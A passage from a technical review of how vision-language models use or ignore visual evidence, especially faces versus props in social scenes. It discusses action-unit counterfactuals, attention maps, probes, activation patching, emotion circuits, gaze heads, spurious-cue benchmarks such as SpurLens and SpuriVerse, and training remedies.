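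None of these editing tests focuses on social scenes. A test for social scenes would edit both the cue a model names and a prop it does not mention, and would include unaltered copies to measure how much the model's answers vary without any edit.

### Switching off facial action units

Faces allow a more precise test because psychologists have a standard list of their movements. An action unit is one elementary movement of the facial muscles, such as lowering the brow (AU4) or pulling up the corners of the lips (AU12). AU12 together with raised cheeks (AU6) is the usual pattern for happiness. Researchers score pain with a fixed formula:

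pain = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

The formula's other units are tightened eyelids (AU7), a wrinkled nose (AU9), a raised upper lip (AU10) and closed eyes (AU43). A tester can use the formula to identify which movements a pain detector should rely on.

In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a small model that first estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each action unit, then predicts pain or an emotion from those values alone. Setting a value to 0 switches that unit off without editing the picture. During training, they penalised the model if switching off a relevant unit failed to move the prediction in the right direction, or if switching off an irrelevant one moved it at all.

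They tested it on 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, leaving one person out of training each time. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which switching off a relevant unit moved the prediction as expected. Invariance is the share in which switching off an irrelevant unit left the prediction almost unchanged.

| | With the penalties | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between units used and the pain formula | 0.57 | 0.08 |
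| Sensitivity | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Invariance | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Pain detection (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.83 |

AUC is the chance that the model rates a random frame showing pain above a random frame without it. The version without penalties detected pain slightly better, even though most of the units it used were not the ones in the formula, so its good detection didn't show that it used the expected cues. The improvement in overlap is less surprising, because the penalties came from the same formula as the test. Huynh and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model follows the formula on new people.

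The researchers then added a small language model to explain the emotion predictions in words. When the language model wrote freely, switching off a unit removed that unit from the explanation only 6% of the time. They next made the language model very unlikely to name any unit with a low value, which raised the figure to 62%. This improvement comes from restricting what the language model can write, so it does not suggest that an ordinary VLM would learn to give faithful reasons.

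A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the face. When the researchers trained the model on a scrambled list of which units belong to which emotion, it followed the scrambled list more closely than the correct one. Switching off a value also doesn't show how the model estimated it. The model might infer raised cheeks from a smiling mouth because the two usually occur together, and its explanation would then include a movement it had not detected.

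## What do measurements inside the model show?

Switching off an action unit was easy because Huynh and colleagues had built their model so that each value stood for one facial movement. In an ordinary VLM, a single picture produces millions of internal values with no such labels. Researchers still try to interpret these values because they could show why a model ignores a crying guest and bases its answer on the cake. The evidence of her distress may never enter the model, for instance because the vision encoder blurs her face. It may also be lost before it reaches the part of the network that writes the answer, or reach that part but have too little influence. Sharper pictures might help if the encoder blurs her face, but not if the evidence gets through and has too little influence.

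Researchers use three tools to investigate these possibilities. Attention maps show which parts of the picture the model draws information from. Probes test whether a property, such as crying, can be read from the model's internal values. Activation patching changes those values to see whether the answer changes.

### Attention to the right region

An attention head is a small component that lets each token collect information from the tokens before it. It gives each of these tokens a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines their vectors in those proportions:

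output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is the vector the head computes for it. An attention map shows the weights on the image patches, usually from the position where the model is about to write its answer. It leaves out the vectors, so a patch can look important on the map but contribute very little.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared attention maps with the regions where annotators had marked the evidence for an answer. In their examples, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the picture, while deeper layers concentrated on a few patches, mostly in the marked region. Across several families of models, the deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture even when the answer was wrong. In one error, the model connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver", probably because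 the two often appear together in its training text.

The attention maps cannot fully support the claim in the paper's title. Attention to a guest's face does not establish that the model recognised her expression, because the vectors for those image patches may represent a face without representing the tears. A model that recognised her distress but did not use it in its answer could produce the same map as one that misclassified her expression.

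Liu and colleagues also used attention to change the input. They picked the 10% of layers that best separated marked from unmarked patches, highlighted the regions those layers attended to, and asked the question again. They report that this consistently improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone because it suggests the pictures contained usable information that had too little effect on the first answer. However, highlighting one region makes the others less prominent, so some of the improvement may come from reducing distraction.

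The maps often contained isolated bright patches in irrelevant places, which the researchers had to replace with the average of the surrounding patches before the maps were useful. Similar patches may help explain why attention maps correlated negatively with the object-removal scores.

The study did not focus on social scenes. Its marked regions show where the evidence is. Marking the evidence is simpler for an object or a printed word than for a quarrel, where the evidence may be how two people face each other.

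### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. To build one for crying, a tester runs many photographs of crying and laughing guests through the model and records a vector h from one layer for each. The tester then chooses weights w and a constant b so that this formula predicts which guests are crying:

P(crying) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

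If the formula works on new photographs, that layer contains information that separates the two groups. Repeating the test at each layer can show where the information becomes harder to read. Garcia and colleagues used a very similar method to predict human ratings of social videos.

A probe can learn a shortcut too. If the laughing guests usually wear party hats, the probe may detect hats instead of laughter, so the photographs need to include hats on both groups. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

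In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the classifier with an image generator and tried to redraw pictures from a model's internal values. The pictures, taken from an existing test, showed animals with the wrong number of legs. Three small models, Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and Qwen3.5 4B, scored close to zero on that test. The researchers took the vectors at the image positions after each model's final layer and trained a connecting network and the generator to turn them back into pictures. They used only ordinary photographs for this training, so the generator was never trained to add legs.

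Two annotators counted the legs in the redrawn animals. Their counts matched the altered picture in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.8% for each of the other two models. Li and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence survived but that the models failed to use it.

The result shows that the image tokens still contained the extra leg. But redrawing an animal requires only the position of each leg, and the models may have failed to count the legs, which they had to do to answer the question. Similarly, a generator might redraw a man's raised arm from the image tokens of a model that had not recognised a threat. So the method can rule out a loss of visual detail, but it can't show whether the model understood what the detail meant.

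The study also provides little evidence about small social cues. The researchers tested coarse properties such as count and colour because earlier work had shown that encoders discard fine detail, and their reconstructions lost fine textures. A model might preserve an animal's leg but lose the direction of someone's glance across a room, because the eyes are much smaller.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could follow an instruction to use a picture or to ignore it. Models made errors in both directions. Shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the picture, one still answered that watermelons are red on the outside. The researchers fine-tuned models on this task and used activation patching to find the layers where the choice between picture and prior knowledge took effect. In those layers, they looked for a single direction u that controlled the choice, which a tester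 can set as follows:

new h = h − (u · h) u + c u

The first two terms remove the vector h's existing component along that direction, and c sets the new value. The researchers report that this improved control over the original models even without an instruction in the prompt.

Such a control, which makes the model rely more on the picture, would not necessarily help with props. It should help when the picture conflicts with what the model has learned, as with an animal that has an extra leg. But when a guest is crying beside a cake, both conflicting cues are in the picture, and the control might strengthen both. A useful control would have to raise the influence of the guest's expression relative to that of the cake.

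### Activation patching with one changed expression

Suppose a tester has two photographs of a guest at a birthday table that are identical except that she is laughing in one and crying in the other. The model has to say whether she is happy or sad.

The tester first runs the model on the laughing photograph and stores the model's internal values. The tester then runs it on the crying photograph to get the normal answer for comparison. In a third run, the tester uses the crying photograph again but replaces the values of one component, such as an attention head, with those stored from the laughing photograph. If the answer moves towards "happy", that component carried information about her expression that can influence the answer. The tester repeats the third run for other components.

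Raw scores, called logits, are more sensitive than the final answer. Let F be the logit for "happy" minus the logit for "sad". Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, give this measure of a component's effect:

effect = (F patched − F crying) / (F laughing − F crying)

In an invented example, F is 4 for the laughing photograph and −2 for the crying one. If overwriting one head raises F from −2 to 2.5, that head's effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. The effect would be 0 if F stayed at −2 and 1 if it rose to 4.

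Patching can isolate the effect of the guest's expression only if the two photographs differ in nothing else. If the laughing guest also wore a party hat, the attention head might carry information about the hat. The model must also respond to the difference in expression. If the cake led it to call both guests happy with equal confidence, the denominator of the fraction would be zero and there would be no effect to trace. In that case, a probe could show whether each layer carried information about the expression, and the tester could trace the cake's influence by patching between a second pair of photographs, one with the cake and one without.

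### Emotion circuits

Zhang and colleagues used a version of this method to look for the components that carry emotion from a picture into the text a model writes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL 4B, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. An image editor made a neutral version of each emotional picture. The model received one of the two pictures with a neutral sentence, such as one about finding paper in a pocket, and had to write an emotional continuation. It wrote about relief and gratitude after a happy picture, and about loneliness after a sad one.

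For each of four emotions, the researchers subtracted the model's internal values for each neutral picture from those for its emotional counterpart, then averaged the differences to get a direction. They chose this method because emotion in a passage of text does not depend on one word, so they could not just compare the logits for "happy" and "sad". They used 250 pairs to compute the directions and another 250 for the analysis.

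Adding a direction to the model's values had the most effect in layers 16 to 22, peaking at layer 19. The researchers then copied values from the emotional run into the neutral one at different positions in the input. In layers 0 to 7, copying at the image positions worked best and raised the measure of expressed emotion by 15.0%. Copying at the prompt's words worked best in layers 8 to 18 (16.2%), and copying at the last position before the model's text worked best from layer 19 onwards (17.3%). Emotional information therefore seems to move from the image positions to the prompt's words, and then to the last position before the model's text.

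To find the heads involved, the researchers patched attention heads one at a time and measured how far the values moved in the direction of the emotion. In the middle layers, few heads were involved in all four emotions, though sadness, anger and fear shared some. In later layers, most of the important heads were involved in every emotion. Blocking the selected heads made the model's angry texts much less angry, while blocking the same number of random heads made little difference. The researchers then traced the heads' inputs back to individual neurons.

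Finally, they strengthened these components without retraining the model. They doubled the selected heads' attention scores for the image and multiplied the selected neurons' output by 1.5. Across nine collections of frames from films, television and online videos, the average score rose from 58.1 to 64.8. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-VL 8B (62.0 to 64.3) and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B (55.9 to 59.6).

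The researchers also strengthened random heads. The table compares the results for Qwen3-VL 4B on three of the collections, each with its own scoring method.

| | MER2023 | CMU-MOSI | OV-MERD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| Random heads strengthened | 56.4 | 53.8 | 41.9 |
| Selected heads strengthened | 59.1 | 55.9 | 47.4 |
| Selected heads and neurons strengthened | 66.0 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

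On the first two collections, randomly chosen heads produced about half the gain of the selected ones, so some of the improvement seems to come from making the model attend more to the picture in general. The selected heads still did better on all three collections, most clearly on OV-MERD+, so the search found heads that matter more than others.

The stronger emotional signal made the model slightly less accurate on neutral pictures. The model correctly labeled 96.6% of them neutral, down from 98.9%, and its descriptions of them became slightly more emotional.

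### Do the circuits respond to faces or props?

The emotion circuits cannot be attributed to faces alone, because the neutral twins often differed in more than the face. The image editor was told to relax the mouth, eyes and brows, but also to remove objects that served only to convey emotion, such as party hats, tear-soaked tissues and threatening weapons. The collection also included animals, cartoon characters and emojis, and the editor had to erase symbols such as hearts and lightning bolts. Any of these differences could have contributed to the direction for an emotion.

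Zhang and colleagues checked that the two pictures in each pair were otherwise alike. Their average similarity was 0.97 in the models' vision encoders, and the models judged the main objects to be the same in at least 96% of pairs. A missing party hat would probably change neither result much. The researchers do not say how many pairs lost a prop, so missing props could account for much of the effect or almost none of it.

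Some of the neurons seem to respond to situations. The researchers found neurons for anger in the middle layers that they associate with ideas such as "killing", while neurons for "angry" itself appeared in later layers. A weapon could activate the middle-layer neurons without anyone looking angry, but an aggressive posture might also activate them.

The improved scores also don't show which cues the model used better. The prompt told it to consider facial expressions and body movements, but also the environment and any subtitles. The model could have gained as much by making better use of a funeral setting as by getting better at recognizing grief.

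The researchers also kept only pictures with a single clear emotion that the model already recognised with high confidence. These choices are sensible for finding a circuit, but they exclude cases where an expression and a prop conflict. A follow-up could make three edited versions of each picture, one with only the expression changed, one with only the prop removed, and one with both changes. If patching showed that different heads carried the two kinds of information, a developer could try to strengthen one kind without the other. If the same heads carried both, strengthening them might increase the influence of both a crying guest's tears and her party hat.

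### Heads that direct the description

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, changed attention itself to find out whether it controls what a model describes. They used comic strips with six panels in a row, which make it clear which part of the picture a description refers to. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B about each panel in turn and measured how much attention every head gave to the panel in question:

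gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

Aₖₖ is the attention that the head gives to panel k when the question is about panel k. The 100 heads with the highest scores, 8.7% of the model's 1,152, are called "gaze heads". When the model described a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

This could have been a side effect of the description, so the researchers forced all the attention that the gaze heads gave the image onto one chosen panel. They then asked the model a general question about the strip. A second model judged that the answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting the same number of other heads had no such effect, and redirecting all 1,152 heads produced nonsense. When the researchers switched panels in the middle of a description, the model kept numbering the panels in order but described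 whichever one the heads were directed to.

The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When the researchers directed the heads to one object and asked what was there, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. Accuracy fell from 80.3% for large objects to 61.7% for small ones, so the method may be less reliable for a distant face or hand.

Not every model has gaze heads. Redirection reached 60% to 83% accuracy in Ovis1.5, InternVL3.5 and the Qwen models tested, but at most 39% in two LLaVA models and 8% in Bunny. The researchers suspect that gaze heads form when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model, but they have not tested this directly.

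These experiments are good evidence that attention in certain heads can determine which region a model describes, but they do not show which feature of the region matters. An answer about the right comic panel may draw on its people, objects or background.

### Comparisons with human attention

Christian and colleagues found that their small captioning models matched human gaze best when the models' attention was almost uniform. They also tested two larger VLMs and several simple maps that involve no understanding of the scene. The table shows how well each matched the students' eye movements, as a percentage of how well one student's matched another's. In the social task, students said what someone in the photograph was paying attention to.

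| | Social task | Social task, centre bias removed | General description | General description, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best small model | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Molmo 7B | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |
| Outlines of the people | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |
| Average gaze on other photographs | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |

In the social task, a map that marked every person matched human gaze better than any model. The map contained no information about where those people were looking or how they felt, so a model could match human gaze well by attending to people, without using any social cue beyond their presence.

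People also tend to look near the centre of a photograph, so the average gaze on other photographs matched the students' gaze well when they gave a general description. The columns with centre bias removed show how much agreement remains after accounting for this habit. Molmo kept most of its agreement, while Qwen3.5's fell by about half when people gave a general description. Molmo's attention therefore follows something specific to each picture, but the comparison does not show what that is.

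The scores for the larger models also come from their best attention heads. Christian and colleagues searched all 784 heads in Molmo for the one that best matched human gaze in each task. They tested the chosen head on separate photographs, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single head may have little influence on what the model writes. The human standard is also modest, as the correlation between two students' eye movements averaged only 0.27 in the social task.

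*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models, like people, prioritize different parts of an image when their goal changes. The study used 4,887 photographs, and for each one, ten people had searched for an object and ten others had studied the scene for a memory test. Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 26B received similar instructions and gave the coordinates of the places they would look.

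The models' choices matched human gaze better when both had the same goal. In photographs that did not contain the object, Qwen's search points had a correlation of 0.45 with the gaze of people searching and 0.19 with that of people studying the picture. Its points for the memory test had a correlation of 0.48 with the gaze of people studying and 0.35 with that of people searching. The searches for an absent object are more revealing because the model could not simply point to the object and had to use knowledge of where, say, a bottle is likely to be.

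Qwen's attention weights during those searches gave a weaker result, correlating at 0.21 with the gaze of people searching and 0.15 with that of people studying. Zhang made the attention maps by choosing the layers that best matched human gaze on 54 other photographs, subtracting background attention, and giving more weight to heads with concentrated attention. The coordinates a model gives and the attention inside it are therefore different kinds of evidence, and if one agrees with people, the other may not.

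The photographs contained no people or animals, so the study does not test social cues. It shows that models encode where objects usually belong and can apply that information to a particular scene. This helps them find a bottle, but similar information may explain why models added people to pictures of tableware.

### Can attention reveal reliance on props?

Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's answers. Redirecting the gaze heads changed what the model described, which supports the view that it does. Liu and colleagues found evidence for the opposite view, since attention to the right region accompanied both right and wrong answers. The two findings are compatible because attention can influence an answer even though an attention map from an ordinary run does not show how much it influenced that run's answer.

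Researchers must also choose which attention map to examine. A model can have more than a thousand heads, and each produces a map for every token the model writes. Researchers could probably find one head that concentrates on the cake and another that concentrates on the guest's face, so they could support whichever explanation they already believed. Averaging over all the heads avoids this choice but mixes influential heads with irrelevant ones.

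The vector for an image patch may also contain information about other parts of the image, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. For example, the vector for a patch of tablecloth may contain information about the cake on it or the people around it. Preventing a model from attending to the cake's patches would therefore not necessarily remove the cake's influence.

Strong attention to a cake is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, though the model may still rely on a cake that gets little attention. To test this, researchers can erase the cake from the picture, as in the object-removal experiments, or replace some of the model's internal values with those from a copy of the picture without the cake.

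A tester could also redirect the model's gaze heads from the cake to the crying guest's face without changing the photograph. Gandikota and Bau did not try this with social questions. If the answer changed to "sad", the model must have been able to use her expression but had given it too little weight. If the answer stayed the same, the tester would still need a probe, or a direct question about her face, to find out whether the model had detected the tears.

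## Where does the reliance come from, and what reduces it?

Researchers have proposed several ways training could teach a model to rely more on a cake than on a guest's face. Captions may name objects but leave out what people are doing to each other and why. Training photographs may mostly show one large, central subject. A model may be able to meet its training objective by matching nouns, or to answer training and test questions from the text alone. Training experiments give some support to all of these explanations except the one about large, central subjects, which is still conjecture. None of these experiments used social scenes.

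### What captions leave out

People who caption a photograph don't write down everything they notice. "A woman at a table with a cake" is a reasonable caption even if she is crying, but it teaches a model nothing about her tears. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) calls such omissions reporting bias. The researchers used linguistics and cognitive science to predict which kinds of information captions would leave out, and confirmed that public training collections lacked them. Models trained on those collections did badly at the corresponding kinds of reasoning. The missing information may explain the poor results, but that reasoning might also be hard for other reasons. The researchers also found that annotators wrote different captions when given different instructions, so developers can correct some of the omissions by changing the instructions.

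Training experiments show more directly that captions affect which cues a model learns. Many captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of web images, repeat words visible in the picture, such as a poster's slogan. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), CLIP models trained on such captions learned the shortcut of spotting text and became good at it, but lost most of their ability to handle other tasks without further training.

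Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2022), in *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions*, found that the attention of VinVL, a captioning model from 2021, was spread more evenly over the picture after fine-tuning on scene descriptions. They took about 15,000 MS-COCO photographs of people, whose existing captions mostly name objects, and asked workers where each picture was taken. They then fine-tuned VinVL on the answers, such as "in the home". VinVL had already trained on the photographs, so only the captions were new.

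The researchers also removed up to three of each scene's most typical objects, such as a fork in a restaurant, from the model's input. This changed the original model's captions 41% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 13% of the time. The difference doesn't prove that the new captions reduced reliance on props, because a caption that names a fork has to change when the fork is removed, while "in a restaurant" can stay the same. The fine-tuned model also still attended most to objects typical of the scene. A classifier could already identify most of the scenes from VinVL's internal values before fine-tuning, so the new captions seem mainly to have changed how the model used information it already had. The experiment tested locations rather than social meaning. A social version would ask annotators what the people in each photograph are doing to each other and why.

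More complete captions wouldn't necessarily help with this. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) found that a CLIP model trained on complete and consistent synthetic captions transferred better to other tasks than one trained on captions written by people. This shows that incomplete or inconsistent captions can harm a model. But the synthetic captions were made from lists of the objects in each picture, and even a full list of objects would leave out the quarrel.

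### Objectives that nouns can satisfy

CLIP and similar models learn by picking out the right caption for each picture in a batch. The standard objective for picture i is to minimise

loss = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s(i, k) is the similarity between picture i and caption k, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when the picture's own caption scores far above the others.

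A batch might contain the captions "a woman comforts a boy", "a dog runs along a beach" and "two men repair a car". A model can match all three to their images using only the nouns. It would need to recognise comforting only if the batch also contained a caption like "a woman scolds a boy", and random batches rarely contain such similar captions.

A bag-of-words model uses words without regard to how they fit together, so it might treat "a red cup on a blue table" and "a blue cup on a red table" as the same. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP has this weakness when it compares pictures with text, but not within pictures or text alone. That suggests its encoders represent which property belongs to which object, but its training didn't require it to use this information for matching. The study tested objects and their attributes,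 so it is not direct evidence about people.

If this explanation is right, training with wrong captions that differ from the correct ones only in the verb should help. Training with similar captions helped in an experiment with cooking videos, discussed under training data below.

### Large subjects and questions that don't need the picture

Wen and colleagues suspected that models respond strongly to large, central objects because training photographs usually put the main subject in the middle. No published experiment seems to have tested this. A simple test would be to train two copies of a small model, one on ordinary photographs and one on the same photographs cropped so that the main subject is often small or near an edge.

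Yang and colleagues show that dominant objects can mislead models. They attribute 37.1% of the 124 cases in SpuriVerse, their collection of misleading questions, to the most eye-catching thing in the picture. For example, a model may answer wrongly about someone sitting in a corner because another person is jumping in the centre. This finding describes the errors but doesn't explain how the models came to make them.

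The evidence about text is stronger. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the questions and answer options from three video tests without the videos. On VideoMME, where guessing would give 25%, GPT-5 scored 48.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. In one quoted example, the question is what a person relies on for support while descending a cliff, and the answer is a rope.

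They conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions in popular tests from text alone. This is too high, because it counts lucky guesses. If GPT-5 could work out a share p of the VideoMME answers and guessed the rest, then

p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.482

which gives p = 31%. The same calculation gives 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, a model could make considerable progress on such a test without getting better at using video.

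Training questions have the same weakness. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30.9% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a widely used training set, without seeing the pictures or videos. Rewarding a model for correct answers to these questions may teach it to pay less attention to what it sees. This could explain why a model ignores a picture altogether, but not why it relies on the cake in the picture instead of the guest's face.

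### How SpurLens finds spurious objects

Researchers also need to find out which cues a trained model relies on, and they can't guess them all. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for these cues when the question is simply whether a picture contains a certain object.

For each object, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a feeder for a bird. OWLv2, a program that detects objects by name, then estimates how likely each of these is to be present in every picture, and SpurLens ranks the pictures accordingly. The model under test receives the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking and answers three versions of the question "Is there a bird?". The spurious gap is

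gap = share of "yes" with the cue − share of "yes" without it

SpurLens calculates this separately for pictures with a bird, where "yes" is right, and for pictures without one, where it is wrong. It then reports the cue with the largest gap. The table shows average results on MS-COCO.

| | Object recognised, cue present (%) | Object recognised, cue absent (%) | Object falsely reported, cue present (%) | Object falsely reported, cue absent (%) |
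|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Every model, including Qwen3.5 from 2026, recognised objects less often without the cue. Recognition fell by 10 to 20 points on this collection and by 6 to 18 points on two others.

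Hosseini and colleagues say that spurious cues increase false reports more than tenfold. On MS-COCO, the increase ranged from about 5 to 23 times across models, and only Qwen3.5's was above ten. On a set of ImageNet pictures, it was about 10 to 26 times. These ratios depend heavily on very low starting rates, such as GPT-4o-mini's 0.2% on ImageNet. The increase in percentage points, between 5 and 19, is a better guide to how often the cue causes a false report.

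The gaps are probably somewhat too large. SpurLens tries many cues and reports the one with the largest gap, measured on the same pictures used to choose it, which favours cues whose gaps are large partly by chance. The researchers compared the gaps with a random baseline and found that chance did not account for them. A more serious problem is that SpurLens compares different photographs instead of erasing the cue from one. A bird at a feeder may be closer to the camera than a bird in a tree, so the photographs without feeders may be harder for reasons unrelated to the feeder.

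### Is the problem in the vision encoder or the language model?

Hosseini and colleagues ran two experiments to find out where the reliance arises. In the first, they deleted the patches containing the object before the vision encoder processed them. On MS-COCO, the three models tested still reported the object in 35% to 40% of the pictures with the cue and about 15% of those without it, so the remaining scene evidently affected their answers. However, the models made false reports much more often on these pictures than on ordinary photographs without the object, perhaps because the missing patches made the pictures unusual or because the shape of the gap suggested what was missing.

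The researchers also showed the models a completely black picture. Qwen2-VL and Llama still reported the object about 5% of the time, but LLaVA never did. So some false reports don't depend on anything visible.

In the second experiment, they left out the language model. They averaged the vision encoder's vectors for each picture and trained a probe to recognise each object from that average. The probe's accuracy fell by about 6 points on average when the cue was absent, a drop similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same collection. They conclude that the vision encoder is itself biased, so changing only the language side can't fully solve the problem.

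The result does not fully support that conclusion. The probe itself may have learned the shortcut, because the object and the cue often appear together in its training pictures. Averaging the vectors also mixes the object with its background. The experiment shows that a shortcut is available in the encoder's output, but a language model that receives each patch separately might be able to avoid it. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that SpurLens does not identify root causes.

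### SpuriVerse and the effect of selection

SpuriVerse covers more kinds of question than SpurLens. GPT-4o wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions from existing tests and attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue. Yang and colleagues accepted 194 of those explanations. For each one, they generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, then kept the 124 cases where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower with the cue. Each case includes the original picture and the ten generated with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions.

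Every model did worse than guessing on the 124 original pictures, partly because of how those pictures were selected. The best commercial model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%, and two open models reached 37.9%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the originals and 47.0% on generated pictures that contained the same cues but were simpler.

The generated pictures are therefore a fairer test, especially for models that were not used in the selection. o3 scored 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37.4% on these pictures, compared with 85.5% and 78.8% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The gap is still large, but the two sets contain different questions. Scores on the generated pictures without the cue would give a better comparison.

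Yang and colleagues don't say how many of the 124 cases involve people, but most of their examples do, such as a model assuming that someone near a lake is wet, or reporting a kick because two people's legs are close together. These questions are about what people are doing or what state they are in, not what they feel or intend. The category that includes the kick comes closest to recognising an interaction, but it contains only two of the 124 cases.

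### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Yang and colleagues told models that the picture might contain spurious features, and asked them to describe these first and then answer without using them. GPT-4o's score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, Llama 3.2 11B's from 35.5% to 50.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two percentage points.

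GPT-4o's gain is inflated because it had got these questions wrong with the ordinary prompt, and almost any change of wording would correct some of those errors. It gained 15 points on the generated pictures. On the original pictures, general step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o less and did not help the other two models.

Hosseini and colleagues had less success with yes-or-no questions about objects. Telling models to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds increased false reports of absent objects when a cue was present, from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA. Asking LLaVA to describe the picture before answering reduced its false reports to 5.6%, but also reduced its recognition of objects without their usual cue from 85.2% to 72.0%. It was apparently answering "yes" less often overall, which reduces false reports without improving its use of the picture.

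These results, and the small gains from telling GPT-4o Mini to ignore the background in action videos, suggest that prompts can change how a model weighs evidence, but not reliably. A prompt for social scenes would also have to avoid making the model ignore objects such as a cake when they are useful evidence.

### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on pictures in which the misleading cue points to a wrong answer, then tested them on cases with other cues. The table shows accuracy on the held-out original pictures and on ordinary questions.

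| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary (%) | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading (%) | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original misleading pictures | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated and ordinary together | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

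Training on the generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on misleading cases, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data halved this loss, but also reduced the gain by about a third. Each test used only about 25 original pictures, although the researchers averaged the results over five splits.

They interpret the improvement as a general skill of avoiding distraction, and the loss as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to reject the most obvious answer. That answer was wrong in every misleading case in both training and testing, so rejecting it would work well on those cases but fail on ordinary questions. Similarly, a model trained only on pictures of quarrels over cake might learn that a cake means nobody is celebrating. Preventing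 this would require training pictures of both cheering and quarrelling, each with and without a cake.

The caption training by Madinei and colleagues is the remedy closest to social scenes, and it greatly reduced mentions of people who weren't there. Fine-tuning has also improved judgements of gaze. But neither experiment tested whether a model would rely on a person's expression rather than a prop that conflicted with it.

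### Wrong captions that keep the objects

Another way to change the training data is to add hard negatives, which are wrong captions that closely resemble the right one. For cooking videos, *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write two kinds that the model being trained can't reject by checking the nouns. One kind changes the verb but keeps the objects, as in whisking an egg instead of cracking it. The other keeps all the actions but changes their order.

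The researchers tested InstrAction on their own benchmark, InstrAct Bench, which includes 2,000 videos with ten captions each, nine of them with the wrong verb. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. ViCLIP, the model InstrAction is built on, scored 14.7%, and the best of the other existing models scored 18.4%. InstrAction scored 28.1% after training only with captions in the wrong order, so its training had not included the kind of wrong caption used in the test. Some of its advantage over ViCLIP may come from the extra training on cooking videos, since the researchers tested ViCLIP without that training.

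In other experiments, the score reached 45.1%, apparently because the training included captions with changed verbs. This result is less impressive, because a model could learn to spot captions altered by a language model, for instance by their slightly odd wording.

Another test avoids this problem by using only real captions. It sorts 16,326 clips into 120 groups by main object, and a model must match clips and captions within each group. InstrAction put the right match first 34.5% of the time, compared with 30.7% for VideoPrism, the strongest existing model tested. The method therefore seems to help models distinguish actions, though less than the results on artificial captions suggest.

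The researchers tested only cooking videos, but the same approach would suit social scenes. For example, "A woman scolds a boy" is a natural wrong caption for a picture of a woman comforting a boy. Developers would need to check each altered caption, because the volunteers in the begging experiment showed that some social captions can't be ruled out from a photograph.

### Removing questions that don't need the picture

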